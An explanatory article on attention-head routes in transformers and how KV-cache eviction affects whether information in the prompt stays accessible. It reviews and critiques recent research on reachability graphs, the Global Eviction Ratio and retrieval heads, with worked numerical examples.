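# Attention-head routes in transformers: when information in the context stays accessible

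## How attention heads move information, and what a cached token is

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and predicts the next token. Information moves from earlier tokens to later ones only through attention, which many small units called attention heads perform in parallel. As the model writes, it keeps a memory of the text so far, called the key-value (KV) cache, for these heads to read. With long texts, the cache grows so large that engineers delete parts of it, often separately for each head. A fact in the prompt can then be missing from the cache for some heads but present for others, which raises the question of whether the model can still use it.

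In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) ask separately whether information is still in the cache, whether attention can still reach it, and whether the model uses it when generating text. They argue that ordinary benchmarks don't separate these questions. A model may answer correctly because a spare copy made up for what compression removed, or incorrectly because the question was too hard for it even without compression.

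Suppose a prompt opens with "The code is 4729", continues for some pages about other things and ends with "What is the code? Answer:". To simplify the arithmetic, this example treats "4729" as a single token, although many models would split it. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) planted similar facts ("Let zq = 4729") in reasoning that models had written, and decided separately for each head which copies to keep.

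### From the number to the answer

At each token's position, the model maintains a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The paper reports hints that some heads and neurons remove information by writing the negative of what they read.

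A layer normally has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, while the feed-forward part works within one position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The number 4729 enters the model at one position near the start, so it has to pass through at least one attention head to influence what the model writes after "Answer:".

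A head does this with three kinds of vector, all of which it computes from the residual stream. The query belongs to the position that is reading. The key belongs to a position that the head might read from, and the match between query and key determines how much attention that position gets. The value is the content that the head carries over. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, give the standard formulas. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of position, for a head at position $t$ with residual vector $x_t$:

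$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

The $W$ matrices are fixed after training, and $d_h$ is the length of the head's vectors. The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are positive and sum to 1. The condition $j \le t$ means a position can read only itself and earlier positions. A last matrix, $W_O$, turns the result $o_t$ into a vector of the residual stream's size, and the model adds this vector to the stream at position $t$.

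Suppose there are only three tokens, "code", "4729" and "Answer:", and the head is at the third. The scores below (the products $q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$) and the values are invented. The second coordinate of each value stands for the number 4729 and the first for everything else.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight once "4729" is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "code" | 1 | 0.114 | (4, 0) | 0.731 |
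| "4729" | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 10) | none |
| "Answer:" | 0 | 0.042 | (2, 0) | 0.269 |

The exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 23.80, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The output is 0.114 × (4, 0) + 0.844 × (0, 10) + 0.042 × (2, 0), or about (0.54, 8.44), so most of what the head writes comes from "4729".

If someone deletes the middle token from this head's memory, the weights still have to sum to 1. As Datta, Neeraj and colleagues (2026), in *ManifoldKV*, write out, attention after a deletion is the same calculation over whatever keys and values remain. The output becomes (3.46, 0). The number has disappeared, and the head has not fallen silent: it now writes six times as much of "everything else" as before. Go and Park have a closed formula for the change when token $j$ goes:

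$$\Delta o_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

For "4729" the fraction is 5.40 and the change is (+2.92, −8.44), which agrees with the direct calculation. Deleting "code" instead would shift the output only to (0.09, 9.53). Deleting a token changes a head's output little if the head gave that token little weight, or if the output was already close to the token's value.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

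The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, while the values and $W_O$ determine what is added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable parts of a head, the query-key part and the output-value part. In their thought experiment, the model is run once to record every head's attention weights, then again with those weights fixed so that only the copied content can vary. In the simplified, attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

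The separation matters for deletion because either part can fail without the other. Deleting a cached token removes both its key and its value. But suppose nothing is deleted and a fourth token, perhaps another code mentioned elsewhere in the prompt, has a score of 5. The weight on "4729" drops from 0.84 to 0.12. Its value is still in the cache, unchanged, but very little of it reaches the head's output.

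All heads in a layer work in parallel on the same input. Programmers usually describe the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own matrix and adding the results:

$$\text{attention output at } t = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}$$

This identity is exact, and it explains why the model may still be able to use a token after one head loses its copy. Suppose a second head in the layer gives "4729" a weight of 0.3 and writes it in the same direction of the residual stream. Together the two heads contribute 8.44 + 3.0 = 11.44 in that direction. If the first head loses its copy, 3.0 remains. The formula doesn't determine whether 3.0 is enough to make the model write "4729", because that depends on everything else in the stream and on what later layers do with it. The heads' contributions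 are unlikely to be equal, because some heads, called retrieval heads, put most of their weight on whichever token the model is about to copy.

### Direct routes and routes through other tokens

In the simplest route, described above, a head at the answer position reads directly from the number's position. Heads in successive layers can also move the number in steps. A head in an early layer may copy the number to a later token, such as the full stop that follows, and a head in a higher layer may read it from there. The second head does not need access to the original token.

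Kamath and colleagues suspected a chain like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". They hypothesized that one step copies the letter B onto the "1945" token, and that a head at the final position then attends to that token, because the model has marked it as the correct answer, and picks up the letter. They found that the heads involved do respond to such a mark, and that altering the mark changed the model's choice. These results support their account of which token the heads attend to, but are weaker evidence that the letter is copied.

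Earlier heads can also affect a route without carrying the fact itself. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced this to two steps. First, some heads move information from the first "Aunt" to the adjacent "Sally" token, which labels that position as an aunt's name. Then heads at the second "Aunt" attend to a name with that label and copy it. Similarly, a head can probably find "4729" as "the code" only because an earlier head has already moved "code" into that position's residual stream. The key for "4729" then contains the label, and deleting the word "code" afterwards does not remove it.

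Kamath and colleagues note that the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points. If a path can go through any one of $H$ heads in each layer or skip the layer, $L$ layers allow $(H+1)^L$ sequences of heads, before counting the choice of intermediate tokens. For a model with 64 layers of 32 heads, that is about $10^{97}$. One can draw these paths as a graph and check whether any connection from the evidence to the output remains, but the graph does not show how much information passes along it. Elhage and colleagues could write a whole model as a sum over its paths because their models had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. In a full-sized model, feed-forward layers transform the information passing between heads, so contributions along different paths no longer simply add up.

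### The KV cache

Because each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so the model can compute them once and keep them. The model first reads the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which fills the cache with a key and a value for every prompt token. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each decoding step computes a query, key and value for the newest token, compares the query with all the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. Queries are used only in the current step, so [the cache does not hold them]. A cached token is therefore a set of key and value vectors, and does not include the word itself or its residual stream.

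In older designs every head had its own keys and values. Most open models now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, a KV head. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, an open model from April 2026, is a convenient case because all its layers are alike. According to Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of open models, it has 64 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, which gives 128 numbers per head. With 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

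$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 64 \text{ layers} = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ KiB}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. At the model's full context of 131,072 tokens the cache comes to 32 GiB. Raschka adds that a server can share one copy of the model's weights among all its users, while every active conversation needs a cache of its own. The shortage is just as real on small machines: Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, report that Qwen3-32B, with its weights squeezed to 4 bits each, runs out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card after roughly 24,000 generated tokens.

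Granite caches 64 layers × 8 KV heads = 512 entries for each token, and "a copy of the fact" means one of these entries. Each is a different 128-number projection of the residual stream, taken at a different depth or through different matrices, so one entry may help its heads find "4729" while the number can't be recovered from another. Four query heads read each entry, so deleting it removes it for all four.

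Many recent models no longer work this way. A vision-language model that NVIDIA released in October 2026 has eight attention layers with a growing cache, which together add only 8 KiB per token. Most of its other sequence-mixing layers are Mamba-2 layers, which, as Raschka explains, keep a fixed-size state instead. Each token in such a model has far fewer cache entries that can be lost, and some of its information may persist in the fixed-size state. Wang and colleagues studied Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues studied the Llama and Qwen families, so their findings may not apply to these hybrids.

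### Eviction, selection and other interventions

Eviction is the permanent deletion of a token's key and value from the cache of one or more KV heads. A common measure of its severity is the compression level $r$, the fraction of entries removed. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) applies $r$ to each KV head after prefill, so each head keeps $\lfloor (1-r)T \rfloor$ of $T$ context tokens. At $r = 0.9$ and full context, each of Granite's KV heads would keep 13,107 tokens, and an average token would retain about 51 of its 512 entries. The heads may choose different tokens, so one token can keep hundreds of entries while another loses all of them.

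Methods also differ in when they evict. Some evict once, at the end of prefill, when all later prompt tokens have already been able to attend to the number and copy information from it. Others evict repeatedly during decoding. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, each head has a fixed budget plus a small buffer for recent tokens, and whenever the buffer fills, the head's cache is cut back to its budget. The scheme evicts pairs independently in each layer and KV head, and never restores them.

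Sparse selection also lets a head read only a subset of tokens at each step, but unlike eviction, it keeps every key-value pair in memory, so a token that the head skips at one step is available at the next. Mistral Large 4, for example, selects 2,048 tokens for its attention to read, and Raschka stresses that this saves work without limiting the stored history to 2,048 tokens. If "4729" is not selected while the model writes "The code is", it can still be selected one token later. If it had been evicted from every KV head, the model could no longer read its original entries.

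Eviction does not always free memory. Mao and colleagues explain that common serving software allocates memory in blocks of about 16 tokens and frees a block only when it is empty. Evicting 14,400 of 16,000 tokens can leave the remaining 1,600 scattered over nearly all of the roughly 1,000 blocks, so almost no memory is freed unless the software also moves those tokens together. Attention heads cannot read an evicted entry, whether or not its memory has been freed.

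To learn which heads matter, researchers often intervene on the heads themselves. One method, ablation, disables a component or replaces its output with an uninformative one to see what changes. Ablating the head in the worked example would change its output to (0, 0) or some average, whereas eviction left the head running, with an output of (3.46, 0).

Patching measures the causal effect of an activation (any vector the model computes) by replacing it in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, one might run the prompt once with 4729 and once with 8316, insert one head's output from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer moves towards 8316.

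## The view that one surviving route keeps information accessible

The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so a model can lose one head's copy of "4729" and still write the number. This may mean that most copies are redundant and that compression does serious harm only when it removes the last one. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues developed this view most fully in March 2026, with formal definitions, propositions and an experiment on five models. They argue that the amount of memory left in the cache matters much less than whether at least one usable route still connects the question to the evidence.

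The view would explain why compression does little damage at first. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, deleted half of the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, and its average score on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks, fell only from 95.3 to 92.2. The score was 75.9 with three quarters of the cache gone and 30.6 with 90% gone. If every entry held its own useful information, deleting the first half should have lowered the score by far more than three points. Part of the explanation is surely that a good scoring method deletes the least useful tokens first, but spare copies would produce the same pattern even if the method scored tokens poorly.

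Other work on eviction also supports this view. Wang and colleagues write that a token is lost only when all KV heads happen to drop it. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (2026) describes a method that makes heads keep different tokens. Removing that requirement lowered the method's score to 34.61, and removing the equivalent requirement across layers lowered it further, to 30.87.

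### Attention as a graph

To make "route" precise, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues turn a model's attention into a graph. Each node is a pair $(\ell, i)$, meaning token position $i$ at layer $\ell$. Write $A_{\ell,h}(i,j)$ for the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to position $j$ when it reads on behalf of position $i$, and choose a threshold $\varepsilon \ge 0$. The token-attention graph has the edges

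$$E = \{(\ell,i)\to(\ell,j) \;:\; A_{\ell,h}(i,j) > \varepsilon \text{ for some head } h\}$$

An arrow points from the position that reads to the position it reads from, so information travels against the arrows. After compression at level $r$, head $h$ in layer $\ell$ holds only a subset $U_{\ell,h}$ of the positions. The compressed graph keeps an edge only if some head both gives $j$ enough weight and still holds it:

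$$E_r = \{(\ell,i)\to(\ell,j) \;:\; A_{\ell,h}(i,j) > \varepsilon \text{ and } j \in U_{\ell,h} \text{ for some head } h\}$$

In the earlier worked example, one head at "Answer:" gave "4729" a weight of 0.84 and a second head gave it 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, either head is enough for an edge from "Answer:" to "4729", so removing the edge requires deleting the number from both heads. The graph does not show that deleting it from the first head alone cuts the signal from 11.44 to 3.0.

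Let $q$ be the position of the question and $T_{\text{ans}}$ the set of context tokens that contain the answer. $R_r(q)$ is the set of positions that one can get to from $q$ by following arrows in the compressed graph. The reachability event is

$$C_r(q): \quad T_{\text{ans}} \cap R_r(q) \neq \emptyset$$

or in words, at least one answer token is still reachable from the question.

The definition has to be changed before it can handle routes of more than one read, because it keeps every edge inside a single layer. All positions in a layer read at the same time, so information can't follow a path of two reads within one layer. Suppose that in layer 5 "Answer:" reads the full stop after the number, and the full stop reads "4729". The graph contains a path from "Answer:" to "4729", but the number doesn't reach "Answer:" because the full stop hasn't received it yet. The full stop would have to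 read the number in an earlier layer. Connecting each layer to the next, and adding an edge from each position to itself for the residual stream, leaves only paths that information could take. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues remark that connecting successive layers gives the same reachability as the within-layer graph, but this isn't quite right, because the within-layer graph also includes paths like the one in the example.

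Choosing the threshold $\varepsilon$ is a harder problem. Because attention weights are always positive, setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives every position an edge to every earlier position that any head still holds, so the graph shows only which entries survived. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the graph depends on the value chosen. In the earlier example with a competing code elsewhere in the prompt, the weight on "4729" dropped to 0.12. With the same model and prompt, the number is therefore reachable at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but not at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

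No cutoff $\varepsilon$ for the attention weight is obviously right. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average weight is 0.001, and several heads with small weights can together write a strong signal. A small weight can also matter if the value vector is long. Devoto and colleagues measure an entry's effect by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. This product would be a better criterion for an edge, but it would still need a cutoff.

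Deletion can even create edges. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues treat their compressed graph as equivalent to removing the deleted positions and rescaling the remaining weights, but rescaling can push a weight over the threshold. When the head in the worked example could no longer attend to "4729", its weight on "Answer:" itself rose from 0.04 to 0.27, crossing a threshold of 0.1. Deleting irrelevant tokens can also lift a weak connection to the evidence above the threshold.

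### Token-route lottery tickets

In machine learning, the lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can do as well as the whole when trained alone. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues propose a counterpart for attention, the token-route lottery ticket. Here the small part is a set of connections between tokens in one particular prompt, and the model's weights stay as they are. A subgraph of the compressed graph is a ticket if it satisfies two conditions:

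1. It contains a path from the question to at least one answer token.
2. The model still gives the correct output when its attention may use only the edges of that subgraph.

The second condition matters more because a path alone could be too weak to influence the answer or could lead to only part of the evidence. Together, the two conditions describe what someone would want to preserve when compressing a cache.

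However, the concept may not explain anything. If $\varepsilon = 0$ and the model answers correctly after compression, with an answer token still reachable, then the entire compressed graph satisfies both conditions, so a ticket exists by definition. The substantive claim is that a small ticket exists, one that could survive when nearly everything else is gone. The evidence for this is indirect. On the simplest task in the experiment, accuracy sometimes rose at intermediate levels of compression, especially for Qwen 2.5 7B when the pruning method was given the candidate questions in advance. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that pruning had removed interfering routes and left a sparse working set intact. They may be right, but rescaling the weights would also strengthen whatever evidence survived, even if the graph had no special structure.

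### Counting the answer tokens that every head has lost

The quantity that the experiment actually measures is simpler and doesn't involve the threshold. Let $S_h(t,r)$ be 1 if head $h$ still holds token $t$ at compression level $r$, and 0 if it doesn't. The Global Eviction Ratio (GER) is the share of answer tokens for which this is 0 in every head:

$$\text{GER}(r) = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{ans}}|} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{ans}}} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_{h} S_h(t,r) = 0\right]$$

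Suppose the model splits 4729 into four tokens, one for each digit, and has three heads.

| Answer token | Head A | Head B | Head C | Lost from every head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | kept | kept | deleted | no |
| 7 | deleted | deleted | deleted | yes |
| 2 | deleted | deleted | kept | no |
| 9 | kept | deleted | deleted | no |

Eight of the twelve entries are gone, but only the 7 is gone from every head, so GER = 1/4. With eight deletions, GER could have ranged from 0, if each digit survived in one head, to 0.5, if all three heads kept the digit 4 and one of them also kept another digit. GER therefore reflects whether the heads lost the same tokens or different ones, which the compression level does not.

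The example also shows that GER and the reachability event measure different things. The event requires only one reachable answer token, so it holds here even though the model could at best read "4_29". A GER of 0.25 may be as bad as a GER of 1 when the answer is a code, but it may hardly matter when the answer is a long description. GER can also understate the loss, because it counts a token as surviving even if the only head that holds it barely attends to it.

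More troubling is that the definition leaves open which heads to count. It sums over "the head set" without a layer index, although the same paper uses separate indices for layer and head elsewhere. GER could mean that a token has vanished from all heads in one layer, perhaps averaged over layers, or that it has vanished from every head in every layer. These are very different events. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers with 8 KV heads each. If every head independently kept a random tenth of the tokens, the chance that all the heads in a given layer would drop a particular token is

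$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

while the chance that all 256 heads in the model would drop it is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. On the second reading, GER should be practically zero at 90% compression unless the heads tend to discard the same tokens. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that it rises sharply there. So either they counted within layers, in which case a token with a high GER may still sit in the cache of many other layers, or the heads' choices overlap heavily.

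### How much protection spare copies give

Proposition 1 turns the intuition about spare copies into a bound. Assume that the uncompressed graph contains at least $k$ routes from the question to an answer token $t$, and that no two of them use the same head's edges. Assume also that $t$ survives in each head independently, with probability at least $p$. Then

$$\Pr[t \text{ is still reachable}] \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^k$$

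Each route fails with probability at most $1-p$, and the failures are independent, so all $k$ routes fail with probability at most $(1-p)^k$. The chance of losing every route therefore shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

At a compression level of 0.9, an average head keeps an average token with probability $p = 0.1$. For answer tokens, $p$ should be higher if the scoring method works. The table gives the bound at $p = 0.1$ and, for comparison, at $p = 0.5$. The last column covers routes that consist of two reads, where an intermediate token must also survive.

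| Routes $k$ | One read, $p = 0.5$ | One read, $p = 0.1$ | Two reads, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

If half the cache is removed, a token with eight routes will almost certainly remain reachable. At 90% compression, eight routes give it only slightly better than even odds, and a 95% chance would take 29 routes. The number of routes, $k$, counts only the heads that would read the token when the model needs it. If only a few specialised heads do that, $k$ is small no matter how many heads hold a copy.

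The last column matters because the proposition applies to routes in general, but its assumption covers only the survival of $t$ itself. A route of $m$ reads passes through $m-1$ intermediate tokens, which can also disappear. If every entry on the route survives independently with probability $p$, the whole route survives with probability $p^m$, and the bound becomes $1-(1-p^m)^k$, so the original formula is valid only for $m = 1$.

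How serious this is depends on when entries are deleted. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues ran their experiment with NVIDIA's *kvpress*, an open-source library of compression methods. Its standard pipeline prunes only the context, during prefill, and leaves the question and the generated answer alone. Devoto and colleagues, who built the library, explain that it prunes each layer's entries just after that layer finishes its attention, so the context tokens have already read one another through the full cache. A route can therefore break at only one point, where a question or answer token reads from the pruned context, and it needs one surviving entry there, however long the route is. This makes the two-read column too pessimistic for this experiment. The column applies better to methods that keep evicting entries during generation, because an entry may be deleted before a later token reads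 it.

Independence is the other doubtful assumption. It fails completely when all heads share one mask, as in the schemes that *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) considers, because each position is kept or evicted in every head at once. Eight routes then survive or disappear together, and the probability that at least one remains is 0.1 instead of 0.57. Separate masks don't guarantee independence either, since different heads may give high scores to the same tokens. *Ada-KV* (2024), the basis for one of the two pruning methods in the experiment, also selects the largest attention weights across all heads in a layer, so keeping an entry in one head can displace an entry in another.

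### When no route is left

Proposition 2 covers the opposite case, where at some compression level no answer token is reachable from the question, and the model had not copied the answer into anything still reachable before the deletion. Attention then cannot bring the answer into the model's hidden states, and the model must rely on what it learned in training. In the proof sketch, each head's output is a weighted sum of surviving value vectors, so if none of those vectors contains the answer, no sequence of such sums can produce it.

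Given its assumption about copying, this view is close to a tautology, so it depends almost entirely on whether that assumption holds. By the time the library prunes a layer, later tokens may already have copied all or part of the number. GER would count "4729" as lost even if a head at "Answer:" could still read a copy at the full stop after the number. The compressed graph would also miss this route, because it deletes the edge from the full stop to "4729" even though that read has already happened.

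Ananthanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote as a degenerate case. They argue that little such copying can be happening at extreme compression, because GER and hallucination are correlated. But they also use that correlation as evidence that losing the answer tokens causes hallucination, and it can't independently support both that conclusion and the assumption behind it. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, regard copying as the normal reason eviction works, but allow that isolated facts such as passwords may exist only in their original entries. If they are right, the assumption is more plausible for an isolated fact like "4729" than for ordinary prose.

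Even with all routes gone, the model won't necessarily give a wrong answer. One passage in the experiment places "the Stones of Pharaohs" on the Giza Plateau, and a question asks for the city, which is Cairo. A model that could read only "Giza" would have a good chance of guessing it. The proposition establishes only that a correct answer is no longer grounded in the lost text. The model may still guess well, invent something or decline to answer.

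### The experiment

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tested Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B). They wrote seven sets of questions about short synthetic passages, mostly on invented people, places and creatures, so that models would have to rely on the passage. They scored answers by token-level F1, which combines the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model produced with the share of the model's tokens that were correct. The table gives the scores with the full cache.

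| Task | What a typical question asks for | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a stated fact, such as a footballer's nationality | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Knowledge manipulation | something derived from the text, such as a first name | 91.3 | 92.2 |
| Multi presence | a fact about something mentioned repeatedly | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| Multi entity | which of several people or works fits a description | 80.3 | 77.5 |
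| Long context | a fact from a longer passage | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Coreference | what "he" does for a living | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| Hops | a chain of linked facts about an ancient city | 31.5 | 27.1 |

They computed an importance score for every token in the cache with Devoto and colleagues' method. It models future queries as draws from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the queries seen so far, calculates the average attention each key would receive from them, and multiplies that by the length of the token's value vector. One of the two pruning methods cut the passage into contiguous chunks and removed the lowest-scoring tokens from each. The other, based on Ada-KV, ranked entries across heads, so some heads could keep more than others. Compression ranged from 10% to 90%. In the main condition, the model received the question only after pruning. In a second condition, it received a list of candidate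 questions before pruning.

On knowledge manipulation, both models in the table kept accuracy above 90 until about 40% of the cache had been removed. According to the appendix, which adds the other three models, accuracy collapsed between 70% and 90% compression across model sizes, and larger models were not systematically more robust. The hallucination rate changed more abruptly, jumping near 90% compression in all five models and with both pruning methods. GER rose with it, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. They interpret the jump as a phase transition in which the model works while some route survives and fails once compression has cut them all.

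The results on chained questions fit this account rather well, since accuracy fell faster on the hops task than on direct retrieval. If a question needs four separate facts and each is still reachable with probability 0.57, all four are reachable only 11% of the time. But even with the full cache, the models scored only about 30 on this task, so many of their errors were not caused by deleting tokens.

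The passages are also very short for a test of cache compression. Even the "long context" ones have roughly a thousand tokens, whereas people compress caches to handle a hundred thousand or more. Coreference passages have only a few dozen tokens, so at 90% compression an average head keeps a handful. A model would very likely struggle under those conditions, whatever the structure of its routes.

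### Whether lost routes explain the jump near 90%

Errors can jump without anything like a phase transition. If eight heads in a layer each delete a fraction $r$ of tokens, independently and at random, the expected share of tokens lost from all eight is $r^8$, which is 0.004 at 50% compression, 0.06 at 70%, 0.17 at 80% and 0.43 at 90%. The curve is smooth, but plotted in steps of ten points, it stays nearly flat for most of the range and then climbs steeply. In that sense, the reachability account predicts the right general shape without a critical point.

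The experiment's range makes a critical point hard to establish. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate how fast hallucination grows with compression and report that this rate peaks sharply near a compression level of 0.9. But 0.9 is also the highest level they tested. Showing a peak would require testing higher levels, such as 0.95 or 0.98, and finding that the rate falls again.

Comparing models causes more difficulty for the simple version of the theory. Qwen 2.5 3B has two KV heads per layer, and the 14B model has eight. If the number of heads per layer determined redundancy, the small model should lose as many tokens at about 66% compression as the large one does at 90%, since $0.66^2$ and $0.9^8$ are both about 0.43. But the appendix reports a similar hallucination jump in both. Counting heads across all layers doesn't help, because with so many copies, random deletion should leave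 GER near zero in both models until compression is well above 90%. Something other than the number of heads must determine where the jump occurs, perhaps how many heads read the answer or how much the heads' choices overlap.

The 90% limit is also not constant across transformer models. Both pruning methods in the experiment used the same importance scores, and the choice of scores makes a large difference. In Devoto and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, their own method scored 30.6 on RULER at 90% compression, while KeyDiff, which keeps tokens whose keys differ most from the others, scored 61.1. Qwen3-8B scored 65.4 with Devoto and colleagues' method at the same compression. These scores measure accuracy, not hallucination, but they suggest that the point of failure depends on the model and the rule for choosing tokens. This is compatible with the reachability account, since a better rule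 would keep the evidence in at least one useful head at higher compression.

The correlation between GER and hallucination is weaker evidence than it looks. More compression raises GER by construction, but it also removes context that helps a model interpret the question, shifts attention weights onto the remaining tokens, and makes the hidden states less like those in training. If any of these other effects causes hallucination, GER and hallucination will rise together even where the missing answer tokens aren't the cause. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues themselves report failures at low GER, which they attribute to "rigidity", a tendency of many heads to concentrate on the same few tokens.

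Experiments on summarisation show that where attention goes can matter separately from what has been deleted. In *Anchoring the Cache*, Fu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compressed the cache of Llama-3-8B while it summarised news articles. With SnapKV, a widely used eviction method, the hallucination score rose from 36.6 to 61.5, 72.0 and 83.1 as they reduced the cache from 1,024 entries per head to 256, 128 and 64. The increase was fairly steady, with no obvious sudden jump, although a fixed number of entries is not directly comparable to a fixed percentage.

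They then took the heads that normally fetch information from the source and stopped them from reading the summary written so far. This restored none of the deleted source tokens, but hallucination on this model was about 5.5 points lower than with the best competing method, averaged over two datasets and four cache sizes. So at least some of the hallucination came from heads reading the wrong text while usable evidence was still in the cache. On Mistral 7B v0.2, however, average hallucination was slightly higher than with the competing method, and on Qwen 2.5 7B it was only half a point lower.

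To isolate the effect of lost routes, one would hold compression fixed, say at 90%, and compare questions whose answer tokens have vanished from every head with questions whose answer tokens survive in at least one. If the reachability account is right, hallucinations should be heavily concentrated in the first group. The published decomposition of failures has exactly this form, splitting the failure probability by whether compression has deleted the answer from all heads:

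$$\Pr(\text{fail}) = \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{lost})\Pr(\text{lost}) + \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{not lost})\Pr(\text{not lost})$$

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues use GER to estimate Pr(lost), but the two can differ widely. If every question in a test loses one of its four answer tokens, GER is 0.25 even though no question has lost its whole answer. A stronger test would be to put the deleted entries back into a single head, leave everything else compressed, and check whether the correct answer returns.

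## The view that a small set of retrieval heads does the work

Restoring deleted cache entries to a single head requires choosing which head. On the reachability account, the choice hardly matters, because the token-attention graph has an edge wherever any head gives the evidence enough weight. On the rival view, it matters a great deal, because a small group of retrieval heads fetches nearly all distant text and most other heads never fetch any, whatever their cache holds. If so, a fact could remain in hundreds of cache entries while the model had no practical way to read it.

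### From induction heads to retrieval heads

The idea grew out of earlier work on copying. Go and Park recount that Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in 2022. These heads detect a repeated pattern in the context and copy the token that followed it the first time. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head at the second B attends to the C.

Induction can't fully explain how a model answers "What is the code? Answer:", because "Answer:" never appeared in front of the number. Once the model has written a 4, though, an induction head could find the earlier 4 and copy the 7 that follows it.

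Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hypothesised that some heads, which they called retrieval heads, copy conditionally, fetching the information needed to answer the question. They looked for these heads in models of 6 billion to 34 billion parameters, whereas Olsson and colleagues had worked mostly with models of under a billion.

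### The retrieval score

Their search relies on the needle-in-a-haystack test. They insert a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. At each token of the model's answer, they note which position every head gives its highest weight. A head earns credit if that position lies inside the needle and holds the very token that the model is writing. If $k$ is the needle's tokens and $g_h$ the tokens that head $h$ copies in this sense, then

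$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the ten-token answer is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with one token per word, and a head behaves as follows.

| Token the model writes | Where the head's highest weight falls | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | "a" in the needle | yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
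| in | first token of the prompt | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | no |
| on | first token of the prompt | no |
| a | an "a" in the surrounding text | no |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | yes |
| day | first token of the prompt | no |

The head copied five of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.5. "Park" did not count because the head attended to a different word in the needle, and the second "a" did not count because the head attended to an "a" in the wrong place.

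The score counts only a head's highest attention weight. A head that puts 0.40 on "Dolores" and 0.41 on the first token of the prompt gets no credit, while a head that puts 0.05 on "Dolores" gets full credit if all its other weights are smaller. The score also doesn't measure what the head then writes into the residual stream, so a high score doesn't establish that the model depends on the head.

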